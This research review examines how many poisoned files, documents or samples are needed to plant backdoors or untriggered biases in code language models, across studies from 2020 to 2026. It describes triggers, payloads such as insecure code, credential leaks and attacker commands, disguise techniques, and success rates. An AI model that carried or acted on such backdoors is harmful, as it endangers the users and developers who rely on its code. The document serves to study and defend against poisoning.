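# How many poisoned files it takes to bias a large code model

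## What is being counted when we ask how many poisoned files are needed?

A code model is a language model that writes, completes or explains computer programs. It may finish the line a programmer is typing, summarise a function, or work as a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands with little supervision. Code models learn programming largely from source code that strangers have published, much of it in public repositories on the website GitHub. A repository contains a project's files and their history. Almost anyone can publish there, so outsiders have a way to influence the models. Data poisoning means publishing or altering training material to change what a model learns.

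Researchers long expressed the amount of poisoned material needed as a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead reported a count of about 250 documents for general language models of very different sizes. Whether anything similar holds for code depends first on what one counts, and researchers have counted quite different things.

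### How public code gets into a model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Post-training is all the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. It usually includes both fine-tuning on example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

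Public code enters the training of Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model for coding agents with 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), at more than one stage. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training a general pretrained model further on trillions of tokens. GitHub material enters this stage as single files, as whole repositories joined into long texts (about 600 billion tokens), and as pull requests, the proposed changes through which outsiders contribute to a project. It enters again later, in reinforcement-learning tasks that the team built from real bug fixes. The fine-tuning data came partly from in-house collections and partly from agent runs that the team had checked by execution, so outsiders have much less opportunity to influence it. One published file can therefore reach the same model alone, inside its repository and as background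 to a pull request, and its publisher doesn't control which of these happen.

Most experiments on code are far smaller and poison only a fine-tuning set. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models from the CodeGen family on Python files from GitHub. This reasonably matched practice at the time, since CodeGen's developers had done the same. In the Qwen recipe, scraped code is used in an earlier training stage, among trillions of tokens. A count from a fine-tuning experiment is relevant to today's public files only if it carries over to that much larger stage.

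Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* that an attacker who contributes to a popular project, or publishes a repository and waits for dataset builders to collect it, controls at most the amount of poisoned code. The model's developers decide how much clean code to include with it.

### Backdoors and untriggered bias

A harmless example helps define the terms. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write the initial code for a deep-learning project, 100 times each, without naming a software library. Either TensorFlow or PyTorch would have worked. GPT-4o-mini used TensorFlow in 97% of its answers and PyTorch in 3%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet used PyTorch every time.

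Suppose a PyTorch enthusiast publishes many files, hoping to change the first model's habit, and that model's successor, after training on them, picks PyTorch in 40% of such projects. The files are poisoned, even if the code in them is harmless, because their author wrote them to change what the model learns. The result is an untriggered bias, a shift in what the model suggests in ordinary contexts. If the successor instead still prefers TensorFlow except when the file contains one particular comment, it has a backdoor. The comment is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor, and the PyTorch import is the payload, the output the attacker wants. In the security literature, the payload is usually an insecure line of code or a harmful command.

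The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the model produces the attacker's output. When the trigger and payload are both unusual, a clean model scores about zero, so the ASR needs no correction. An untriggered bias has to be compared with the clean model's baseline rate. A rise from 3% to 40% is a gain of 37 points, but poisoning can't raise the rate of a model that already chooses PyTorch every time. Such preferences are common. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reviews evidence that models favour particular cloud providers and sometimes replace services in existing code unasked. The baseline also matters for security attacks. For one of the four weaknesses that Aghakhani and colleagues targeted, the unpoisoned model produced the insecure code in at least one of ten suggestions on 12.5% of the prompts.

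The word "trigger" can be misleading in older work on code. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) uses it for any place where a programmer makes a certain choice, such as selecting an encryption mode. Ordinary programmers write such lines every day, so an attack that shifts the choice everywhere is close to an untriggered bias. Schuster and colleagues also ran a targeted version that shifts the choice only in files from one chosen repository. This version is a backdoor in the ordinary sense, with the repository's textual marks as its trigger.

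### Files, samples, documents, tokens

A file is what a programmer saves and publishes. A document is whatever the model's developers feed in as one continuous text, which may be a web page, a file or, in the Qwen recipe, an entire repository. A sample is one training example, and its size depends on the task. Wang and colleagues studied code summarisation, where a sample is a single function with the sentence that describes it. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned agents to leak credentials, and each of its samples is a whole conversation with shell commands in it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) poisoned a pretraining corpus with short documents and followed the effect through to a finished command-line agent, so its unit is the document.

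| Study | One unit is | Poison count | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | a Python file | 800 to 2,400 in most attacks | files from 2,800 repositories |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | a Python file | 160 | 80,000 files |
| Wang and colleagues | a function with its description | 20 | 454,451 samples |
| Souly and colleagues | a document of about 1,680 tokens | 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
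| Hu and colleagues | a document of about 200 tokens | 2,500 in their smallest run on the 100-billion-token corpus with any success | 100 billion tokens |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | a conversation | no success below 750 | 795 to 3,181 clean conversations |

Several of the figures in the table are settings that the experimenters chose, so the table is not a ranking with 20 as the most alarming entry. A more useful figure would be the threshold count, the smallest poison count at which an attack reliably works in a given setting. Finding it takes a series of runs at different counts.

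Counts of files, functions, documents and tokens cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A source file may hold one function or fifty. The 2,500 poisoned documents of Hu and colleagues made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, which works out to about 200 tokens each. At that length, 250 of them hold about 50,000 tokens, while the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues hold 420,000. Token counts can also overstate the amount of poison. Schuster and colleagues made many of their poisoned files by inserting a line or two into an ordinary file, so nearly all the tokens in such a file are harmless code.

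Repetition also makes the count ambiguous. Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 poisoned files by producing 16 versions of each of 10 originals, then trained for up to three epochs, or full passes over the training set. This can be counted as 10 files, 160 files or up to 480 showings of a poisoned file to the model. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) also uses 160 poisoned files among 80,000, but starts from 20 originals. Schuster and colleagues trained one of their two models for one epoch and the other for 30, so 800 poisoned files meant 800 showings for the first and 24,000 for the second. How much the repeats add has to be measured, and it matters in practice when developers delete duplicates before training.

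The count also depends on which files are included. When Schuster and colleagues used 2,400 poisoned files, only a third contained the insecure choice, and in their largest attacks, with 6,000 files, half did. The others show the secure choice outside the target, or keep the model accurate on neighbouring code. An attacker has to publish all of these files, so they all belong in the poison count. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, uses similar companion examples, which are clean twins of the poisoned ones, but classes them as not poisoned.

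Attackers publish repositories, which are larger than any of these units except Qwen-style joined documents. Aghakhani and colleagues collected 18,310 repositories, which yielded 614,901 files after duplicates were removed, or about 34 files per repository. An attacker could spread a hundred poisoned files across a hundred repositories or put them all in one.

### Count and rate

The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned samples in the training data. The poisoning rate is their share of it. If a corpus of *D* tokens contains *N* poisoned documents of *t* tokens each, the rate is

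*r* = *N* × *t* / *D*.

In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, *t* averages 1,680 tokens, so 250 poisoned documents contain 420,000 tokens. Their smallest model has 600 million parameters and their largest 13 billion. The main runs were Chinchilla-optimal, a term from 2022 work on how best to use a fixed amount of computing, which means training on about 20 tokens per parameter. The small model therefore gets 12 billion tokens and the large one 260 billion, so the 420,000 poisoned tokens are 0.0035% of the first corpus and 0.00016% of the second.

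If the poisoning rate is instead fixed at 0.1%, a common figure in earlier work, the attacker needs 12 million poisoned tokens (about 7,100 documents) for the small corpus and 260 million (about 155,000 documents) for the large one.

The risk to large models depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of poisoned documents. If it needs a fixed share, every tenfold increase in clean data multiplies the attacker's work by ten, so only attackers who can produce a great many documents threaten large models. In the 600 billion tokens of joined repositories that the Qwen Team used, 0.1% would be some 357,000 documents of the length above. If it needs a fixed number, the attacker's work stays the same as the corpus grows, while the places to publish poisoned documents multiply and the poison becomes a smaller share of the data, which makes it harder to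 filter out. The number needed might also rise with the corpus, but more slowly. If a tenfold larger corpus required twice the poison, neither rule would hold, but scale would still give developers little protection.

An experiment can distinguish the views only if count and rate do not stay in proportion. Hu and colleagues trained their three main models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison. The comparison is informative about model size, but it cannot separate count from rate because both were constant. Chinchilla-optimal designs do separate them, but they change model size and corpus size together.

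Rates from different studies are no easier to compare than counts, because their denominators differ. Aghakhani and colleagues give theirs as a share of files (0.2%), Wang and colleagues as a share of functions (0.004%), and Hu and colleagues as a share of tokens (0.1%). The rate in *Kerkoporta* is relative to the clean corpus alone, so the share of poison in the final mixture is lower than the stated figure.

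For some kinds of harm, though, the poisoning rate is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage instead of a planted behaviour. They corrupted a share of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of that share. An attacker who wants to cause this kind of damage has to corrupt a noticeable part of the corpus, so 250 documents are unlikely to be enough.

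### What counts as success

A threshold count also depends on the success rate required. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 agents with varying amounts of poison and counted a backdoor as installed when its ASR reached 90%. No backdoor met that standard with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, results depended a good deal on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The 23% run counts as a failure by this standard, but few companies would accept an agent that leaked credentials on almost one in four triggered requests.

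The number of poisoned files needed also depends on how many attempts are counted. With its most effective trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent of Hu and colleagues ran the attacker's command in 50.9% of single attempts. When they drew 32 answers to each prompt, at least one answer contained the command for 92.7% of prompts. Both measures are legitimate, since an attacker often gets many chances, but if the threshold for success were 60%, the attack would meet it only on the second measure.

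Some behaviours are also harder to teach than others. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to teach models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Hu and colleagues wanted models to produce a specific command in a suitable situation, and with 250 documents the success rate was zero in all five settings they tried, each with a single run. Their documents were much shorter, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the behaviour.

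The two studies also measured at different times. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish in pretraining and did not examine whether the backdoor outlasts post-training. Hu and colleagues recorded their zeros on agents that had finished post-training. The success rate can rise between those stages, even though clean training might be expected to weaken the backdoor. At 0.1% poison, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.7% after post-training on the 32-answer measure. They attribute the lower rate to the pretrained model not yet having learned the conversational format of the test requests. Measuring only after pretraining would have greatly understated the poison's effect.

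## How many poisoned files have changed the suggestions of code-completion models?

Since 2020, researchers have changed the suggestions of code-completion models using between 160 and many thousands of poisoned files. The number of files fell sharply between 2020 and 2023, but the experiments also changed. The early ones trained a model on a whole corpus of code that included poisoned files, while most later ones fine-tuned a model that could already generate code.

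### Poisoning the whole training corpus

Schuster and colleagues trained two completion models on code from 2,800 of the most popular Python repositories. One used the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with just over 100 million parameters. The other, Pythia, was an older kind of network that predicts only method and field names. The attacks tried to make the models suggest three insecure choices: an encryption mode that reveals patterns in the data, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, and password hashing with too few rounds.

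The untargeted attacks used 800 files containing the insecure choice for each target, plus 800 companion files for two of the targets that kept the model accurate on neighbouring code. The team put the files for all three targets into one corpus, so the GPT-2 model was trained on about 4,000 poisoned files. The insecure option became its top suggestion in 100%, 90.5% and 77.4% of test files for the three targets, up from 0%, 2.2% and 0.6% in the clean model. Pythia was harder to poison. The obsolete protocol became its top suggestion in 39.5% of files, and the weak encryption mode in none.

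The targeted attacks aim to change suggestions only in one chosen repository. On the GPT-2 model, they used more files than the untargeted attacks and worked less well. Schuster and colleagues made 6,000 files for each target and again combined three targets in one model, for a total of 18,000. The insecure option became the top suggestion in 38% to 50% of files from the chosen repositories, but also in 22% to 25% of files from elsewhere. On Pythia, by contrast, the targeted protocol attack did far better than the untargeted one. The obsolete protocol became the top suggestion in 96.7% of files from the chosen repositories and in 11.7% of files from elsewhere. The weak encryption mode was again never the top suggestion.

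These rates probably slightly overstate how well the attacks would work in practice. The team made the test files the same way it made the poisoned files, by inserting the relevant lines at random places in real code, so the test files resemble the poisoned files more than a programmer's own file would.

The paper does not give the total number of training files, so the poisoning rate can only be roughly estimated. The team set aside 300 repositories for testing. More than 200 of them had over ten files, with an average of 94, which suggests that the training corpus had about 180,000 to 220,000 files. On that estimate, the poisoning rate was around 2% for the untargeted GPT-2 model and 8% or 9% for the targeted models.

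### 160 files in a fine-tuning set

Aghakhani and colleagues took the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen, which had already been trained on several programming languages, and fine-tuned it on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poisoned. They tested four weaknesses in web and database code, with 40 unseen prompts for each. For each weakness, they compared a plain attack, in which the insecure line appears openly in the poisoned code, with two disguised attacks called Covert and TrojanPuzzle. In TrojanPuzzle, part of the insecure line never appears in the training data, and the model has to learn to fill it in.

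The plain attack produced at least one insecure completion among ten for 41.88% of prompts, averaged over the four weaknesses and three epochs. Covert reached 41.25% and TrojanPuzzle 20.42%. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 3.75% on the same prompts. The attacks were meant to work wherever a programmer was writing the relevant kind of code, so this report treats the result as mostly an untriggered bias and compares it with that baseline instead of a "without trigger" figure.

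Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the target. All three attacks did worst on cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the insecure line they wanted the model to write, which occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they had collected. The target lines for the two easiest weaknesses occurred 504 and 87 times. If they are right, an attack needs fewer poisoned files when the insecure line is already more common in ordinary code.

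*An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) introduced CodeBreaker, an attack in which another language model rewrites the insecure line so that security tools overlook it. The experiment again used the 350-million-parameter model, 80,000 files and 160 poisoned files, but 20 of the 160 were secure examples, so 140 contained the insecure line. It also added an explicit trigger and tested prompts with and without it.

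Here the choice of trigger mattered more than the exact payload. When the trigger was a sentence in a comment, one version of CodeBreaker produced the insecure line in 178 of 400 suggestions after one epoch, and in only 2 of 400 without the trigger. When the trigger was an unrelated line of code, it produced the insecure line 173 times with the trigger and 73 times without it. After two more epochs, those counts fell to 153 and 15, so further training mainly reduced insecure suggestions when the trigger was absent. All of these results came from 160 poisoned files, so whether that number was enough for a usable backdoor depended on the trigger and on when training stopped.

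### More poison in the same training set

Neither of these CodeGen experiments shows the effect of using less or more poison. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) tested three poisoning rates on the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model, with about 3 GB of Python as the clean fine-tuning set. The trigger was a licence or copyright notice like those many programmers paste at the top of a file. As in TrojanPuzzle, the model had to fill in a missing part of the payload.

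For the 2% rate, they made 210 versions of each of 40 original files, or 8,400 files in total. By proportion, the 0.2% and 1% rates correspond to about 840 and 4,200 files. These counts are less reliable than the rates, because elsewhere the paper describes poison sets of 3,200 files, 400 of them unaltered, in a test of static analysis (software that scans code for known flaws).

For path traversal, a flaw that exposes files outside the intended folder, the share of suggestions containing the insecure call changed as follows:

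| Poisoning rate | Approximate poison count | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 840 | 13% | 12% |
| 1% | 4,200 | 64% | 7% |
| 2% | 8,400 | 66% | 5% |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the model suggested the insecure call more often than its clean counterpart, but equally often with and without the trigger, so it had a bias but no backdoor. At 1% it had also learned to respond to the trigger, and a further doubling of the poison added almost nothing. If this pattern is general, slightly shifting ordinary suggestions takes fewer poisoned files than planting a backdoor that stays hidden. But the evidence is a few runs with one model, and other targets behaved differently. An attack on password hashing already reached 32% with the trigger and 1% without it at the lowest rate. An attack on database queries never produced a backdoor, reaching 6% with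 the trigger and 4% without it at the highest rate.

Attacks needed more poisoned files when the model had a harder task to learn. In a second attack, Rubel and colleagues required the model to learn a less obvious rule for filling in the missing part. At 2% poison, the 350-million-parameter model produced the insecure line in 64% of triggered suggestions for path traversal, 41% for unsafe loading of data files and 1% for cross-site scripting. In a third attack, the trigger specified which words the model should copy from the prompt. At 2% poison, this attack succeeded at most 23.4% of the time. At 10%, or about 42,000 files under the team's procedure, the success rate for the same model reached 47%, but only when it had to choose among three to five words.

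### When the attacker trains the model

Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, used a far more capable model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters. Their method is model poisoning, in which the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result for others to download, so the attacker doesn't need to get files into someone else's training data. The trigger is the formatting of the programmer's code, which many editors apply automatically, so a victim can activate the backdoor without typing anything unusual.

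The training set for each of five weaknesses held 13,638 to 32,706 samples, half of them poisoned. On real scripts relevant to the weakness, the model wrote vulnerable code for 35.3% to 95.2% of prompts in the trigger style and 1.1% to 9.5% of other prompts. The triggered rate was lowest for database queries, as it was in one of the attacks by Rubel and colleagues.

An attacker who controls training has no reason to limit the number of poisoned files, so these counts are little help in estimating how many public files an attack would need. Two side experiments are more relevant. In one, Tran and colleagues scanned six million public scripts for code with the chosen weaknesses and fine-tuned a model on what they found. Vulnerable completions rose from 3.4% to 38.2% for poor input checking and from 3.5% to 14.2% for path traversal, but only from 0.5% to 2.3% for cross-site scripting. Nobody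 had written those scripts to influence a model, so ordinary insecure code can also produce a bias that needs no trigger, at least when a developer fine-tunes on nothing else.

The other side experiment diluted the poisoned set with clean scripts. In the full method, the model first learns to recognise formatting styles from more than 100,000 clean scripts, then trains on the poisoned set. With this method, when the attack targeted poor input checking, 97.6% of the code that a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model wrote for triggered prompts was vulnerable. When Tran and colleagues instead mixed the two sets together, the attack failed completely, even though 6% to 12% of the mixture was poisoned. They attribute the failure to the imbalance between clean and poisoned samples.

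That explanation is hard to accept, since Aghakhani and colleagues succeeded with 0.2%. The mixed run also left the model suspiciously unchanged. Its rate on triggered prompts was 3.27%, against 3.28% for the original model, and for another weakness the two models' rates matched to the first decimal place with and without the trigger. Training on more than 100,000 samples should cause at least some drift. Perhaps the training had very little effect, in which case the result is not evidence about dilution.

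### The counts side by side

In the table, success for Schuster and colleagues means that the model's top suggestion was the insecure option. In the CodeGen rows, it means at least one insecure completion in ten, and in the last row, it means that the model's single completion was insecure. Where the attack had no separate trigger, "clean" marks a comparison with the model before poisoning.

| Study and attack | Model | Training data | Poison count | Poisoning rate | Success with trigger, or after poisoning | Comparison |
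|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues, untargeted | GPT-2 design | 2,800 repositories | about 4,000 for three targets | about 2% (estimate) | 77% to 100% | clean: 0% to 2% |
| Schuster and colleagues, targeted | GPT-2 design | 2,800 repositories | 18,000 for three targets | 8% to 9% (estimate) | 38% to 50% | other repositories: 22% to 25% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, plain attack | CodeGen, 350 million | 80,000 files | 160 | 0.2% | 42% | clean: 4% |
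| CodeBreaker, comment trigger, one epoch | CodeGen, 350 million | 80,000 files | 160 | 0.2% | 63% | no trigger: 3% |
| Rubel and colleagues, path traversal | CodeGen, 350 million | about 3 GB | about 840 | 0.2% | 35% | no trigger: 36% |
| Rubel and colleagues, path traversal | CodeGen, 350 million | about 3 GB | about 8,400 | 2% | 84% | no trigger: 15% |
| Tran and colleagues, five weaknesses | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 13,638 to 32,706 samples | half of them | 50% | 35% to 95% | no trigger: 1% to 10% |

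The table shows that a small number of poisoned files can be enough. Two research groups, using different payloads, found that 160 poisoned files in a fine-tuning set of 80,000 changed what a small model suggested. But both groups chose 160 in advance, and 50 files might have worked nearly as well.

The rows also don't establish a trend. In one experiment, 840 poisoned files failed to create a backdoor, while 160 succeeded in another, but the trigger, the payload and the size of the clean set all differed. Even the two rows with identical counts and file totals have different triggers. All the experiments used Python, so the counts may not hold for other languages.

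The results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. The models were tiny compared with the 80-billion-parameter coding model described in the previous section, and they completed a line or a function, whereas current agents edit whole projects. In later work, Rubel and colleagues showed that an attack's success can jump between two poisoning rates and then level off, which a test with a single number of poisoned files cannot reveal. Tran and colleagues showed that a much stronger model, trained to follow instructions and write secure code, can still acquire a backdoor.

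### Adding clean files while the poison stays fixed

Only one of these experiments added clean files to an ordinary training run while keeping the number of poisoned files fixed. Aghakhani and colleagues reused their 160 poisoned files in a set of 160,000 files, which halved the poisoning rate. For path traversal, they also tested a set of 240,000. The figures below again show the share of prompts for which at least one of ten completions was insecure.

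| Test | Files in total | Poisoning rate | Plain attack | Covert | TrojanPuzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weaknesses, average of three epochs | 80,000 | 0.2% | 41.88% | 41.25% | 20.42% |
| Four weaknesses, average of three epochs | 160,000 | 0.1% | 36.25% | 34.79% | 20.0% |
| Path traversal, best of three epochs | 80,000 | 0.2% | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Path traversal, best of three epochs | 240,000 | 0.067% | 77.5% | 80% | 55% |

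Doubling the set lowered the success rates of the plain attack and Covert by about six points each and barely changed TrojanPuzzle's. Tripling it for path traversal made no real difference, since the two rates, 77.5% and 80% of 40 prompts, are one prompt apart. Differences of that size are within the paper's own noise, as it elsewhere gives the plain attack's second-epoch rate at 80,000 files as 72.5% instead of 80%. Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that large models memorise rare training examples, so the poison works as long as it is somewhere in the data.

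The result supports a fixed count over a fixed percentage, at least across this narrow range. If the percentage alone had mattered, cutting it to a third should have had some visible effect, unless the attack had more poison than it needed, which it may well have had. In the path-traversal test of Rubel and colleagues, halving the rate from 2% to 1% barely affected success, while cutting it to 0.2% destroyed the backdoor. A test that starts with more poison than it needs will look like evidence for a fixed count until the poison is diluted far enough. To rule this out, the experiment would have had to vary the poison count at each corpus size and find where the attack begins to fail.

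The clean files are a further reason for caution. In a part of their data with roughly 230,000 files, Aghakhani and colleagues found 88 that used the safe function for sending a file to a user, which their path-traversal attack was meant to displace. At that rate, a set of 80,000 files contains about 30 clean examples of the safe function, and a set of 240,000 contains about 90. The 160 poisoned files therefore outnumbered the clean examples at every size, even though they were a tiny share of the whole corpus.

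For cross-site scripting, by contrast, clean files with the safe function outnumbered the poisoned files. The same part of the data had 1,345 of these clean files, which implies about 460 in the 80,000-file set, or nearly three for each poisoned file. The attacks did worst on this weakness, perhaps because of those clean files, but the rarity of the insecure line may explain the result equally well, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Still, for an attack on ordinary suggestions, it is probably more informative to compare the number of poisoned files with the number of clean files that show the opposite choice than with the size of the corpus.

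Preserving an existing bias took fewer poisoned files than the 160 used to create it. In another test, Aghakhani and colleagues tried to repair models poisoned for path traversal by removing some of their least active neurons and fine-tuning them on 10,000 clean files. After three epochs, the plain attack's success rate had fallen from 80% to 70%, and TrojanPuzzle's from 55% to 37.5%. When ten of the 10,000 files were poisoned, neither rate fell.

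### Why these counts do not carry over to pretraining

The most obvious obstacle to extrapolating these results is the size of the training data. At the average file length in Aghakhani and colleagues' data, 80,000 files come to about 770 MB, or roughly 200 million tokens. The joined repositories in the Qwen recipe contain 600 billion tokens, about 3,000 times as many, and are only part of that model's training data. The fixed-count test varied the size of the training set by a factor of two for most targets and three for one, so it is weak evidence that the result would hold across three further orders of magnitude.

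A larger training set would also contain more clean examples of the safe choice. In 600 billion tokens of similar Python, the 30 files that use the safe file-sending function would become about 90,000, while the number of poisoned files would stay at 160. This is a serious difficulty for an untriggered bias, because each clean file teaches the model to do the opposite in the situation the attacker is targeting. A backdoor with a rare trigger avoids most of this competition, since hardly any clean files contain the trigger. The main attacks of Aghakhani and colleagues targeted common situations, so their count of poisoned files is a particularly poor guide to how many an attack on pretraining would need.

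Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining in what the model has already learned. A CodeGen model has learned Python before fine-tuning begins, and often both the safe and the insecure function, so the poisoned files need only change which one it suggests. In pretraining, a model may be trained on some of the poisoned files before it has learned enough to predict the surrounding code, and whatever it learns from them has to persist through training on the rest of the corpus. In the fine-tuning experiments, the poisoned files were part of the last data the model was trained on, and the researchers tested their effect immediately afterwards.

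Schuster and colleagues found that the same untargeted poison had much less influence when mixed into the full training corpus than when used alone in a final round of fine-tuning on a finished model. For password hashing, the GPT-2 model's average confidence in the insecure value rose from 8% to 24.5% when the poison was in the corpus, and to 100% when it came alone at the end. For the obsolete protocol, Pythia made the insecure option its top suggestion in 39.5% of files after mixed training and in 92.7% after separate fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because the separate fine-tuning also repeated the poison for more epochs and trained the model only on the relevant lines.

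The fine-tuning counts could also be too high, because developers of large models train with different learning rates and batch sizes, and a larger model may need fewer examples to pick up a pattern. But the little direct evidence from pretraining suggests that 160 is too low for at least some kinds of attack, since Hu and colleagues had no success even with 250 short documents.

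## Does the number grow with the size of the training corpus?

For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents needed has barely grown with the corpus over the range researchers have tested. Aghakhani and colleagues varied a fine-tuning set by a factor of two or three. Souly and colleagues later varied a pretraining corpus by a factor of 43, from 6 to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor and 100 were not. But none of Souly's backdoors involved writing code, and later experiments with other behaviours have given mixed results.

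### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents

The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents inserted at random. The backdoor came from Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), who had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the corpus.

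Model and corpus grow together in this design, so a constant number could have two explanations. Extra clean text may make no difference, or it may dilute the poison while larger models compensate by learning more from each example. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. This gave eight combinations of model and corpus. With three poison counts and three random seeds for each, they trained 72 models in total.

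Each poisoned document begins as ordinary text and turns into random tokens after the trigger. The team measured how far a model had learned to do the same by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is, token by token. If a text has *T* tokens and the model gives them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_T, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*).

A text has a perplexity of 50 if every token in it had a one-in-50 chance. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexities. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text is visibly degraded at that level. The increase measures how random the output is, so it can't be read as an attack success rate (ASR). An average increase of 50 could come from mild disorder after every trigger or from complete gibberish after some of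 them.

Few results were close to the threshold for a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase at the end of Chinchilla-optimal training was about 240 for the smallest model and over 400 for the other three, according to Anthropic's charts, published with the paper in October 2025. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four models. With 100 documents, the attack failed on every model.

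The same charts show how many poisoned documents a model had seen when its triggered output began to fall apart:

| Model | Corpus, in tokens | Poisoning rate with 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen before the steep rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6, 12 and 24 billion | 0.007%, 0.0035% and 0.0018% | about 150 to 250 |
| 2 billion | 20, 40 and 80 billion | 0.0021%, 0.0011% and 0.0005% | about 100 to 200 |
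| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 100 to 125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 100 to 125 |

For the two smaller models, the rise came at roughly the same number of poisoned documents in all three corpora, although the largest corpus held four times as much clean text as the smallest. This is the paper's best evidence that corpus size matters little, because the comparison keeps the model the same. It also explains the failures at 100 documents, since those runs ended before the models had seen enough poisoned text.

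A "near-constant" number could still grow slowly with the corpus. The team tried only three counts, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could differ between corpora. Suppose it was just over 100 for the 6-billion-token corpus and exactly 250 for the 260-billion-token one. The number needed would then have grown 2.5-fold while the corpus grew 43-fold, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of corpus size. A fixed percentage would have required 43 times as many documents. If the fourth-root growth continued, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would still take only about 600 documents.

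This bound also reflects any advantage the attacker gained from larger models. For a single model, the corpus varied only fourfold, and the threshold could have doubled over that range while staying between 100 and 250. The learning curves make such a doubling unlikely, but three runs per setting are too few to rule out a smaller increase.

### Switching languages instead of producing gibberish

Gibberish may be unusually easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through pretraining and continued for 300 steps, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. At 1,024 texts per step, that is roughly 300 to 15,000 poisoned texts.

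Models trained on the same number of poisoned texts had similar success rates, whatever the poisoning rate. A run at 0.1% processes about fifty times as much text as a run at 5% to reach the same number of poisoned texts, so a strong dilution effect should have been visible. The model needed more poisoned texts when many of them shared a training batch, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

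In another test, the team took snapshots of the model after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned texts. Four batches gave a high success rate in every case, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no clear effect. But four full batches hold about 4,100 texts, many more than 250. Even if the number needed stays the same as the corpus grows, it can be quite different for another behaviour or another way of arranging the poison.

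### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that the team could vary the amount of clean data a hundredfold for one model. They trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. With datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many examples were poisoned. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but it needed more poisoned examples than Llama. OpenAI does not publish the details of that service, so they could not tell why GPT-3.5-turbo needed more.

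GPT-3.5-turbo was also trained to switch to German. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. Most settings had two or three runs, but most of those at the largest size had only one.

The makeup of the clean examples limits how far these results apply to code. The Llama datasets combined poisoned examples, an equal number of harmful requests that the model refused, and harmless instructions. A dataset of 100,000 with 50 poisoned examples therefore had only 50 refusals, and the other 99,900 examples were irrelevant to whether the model should refuse. Enlarging the dataset added only unrelated data, whereas a larger code corpus brings more safe examples that compete with the poisoned ones.

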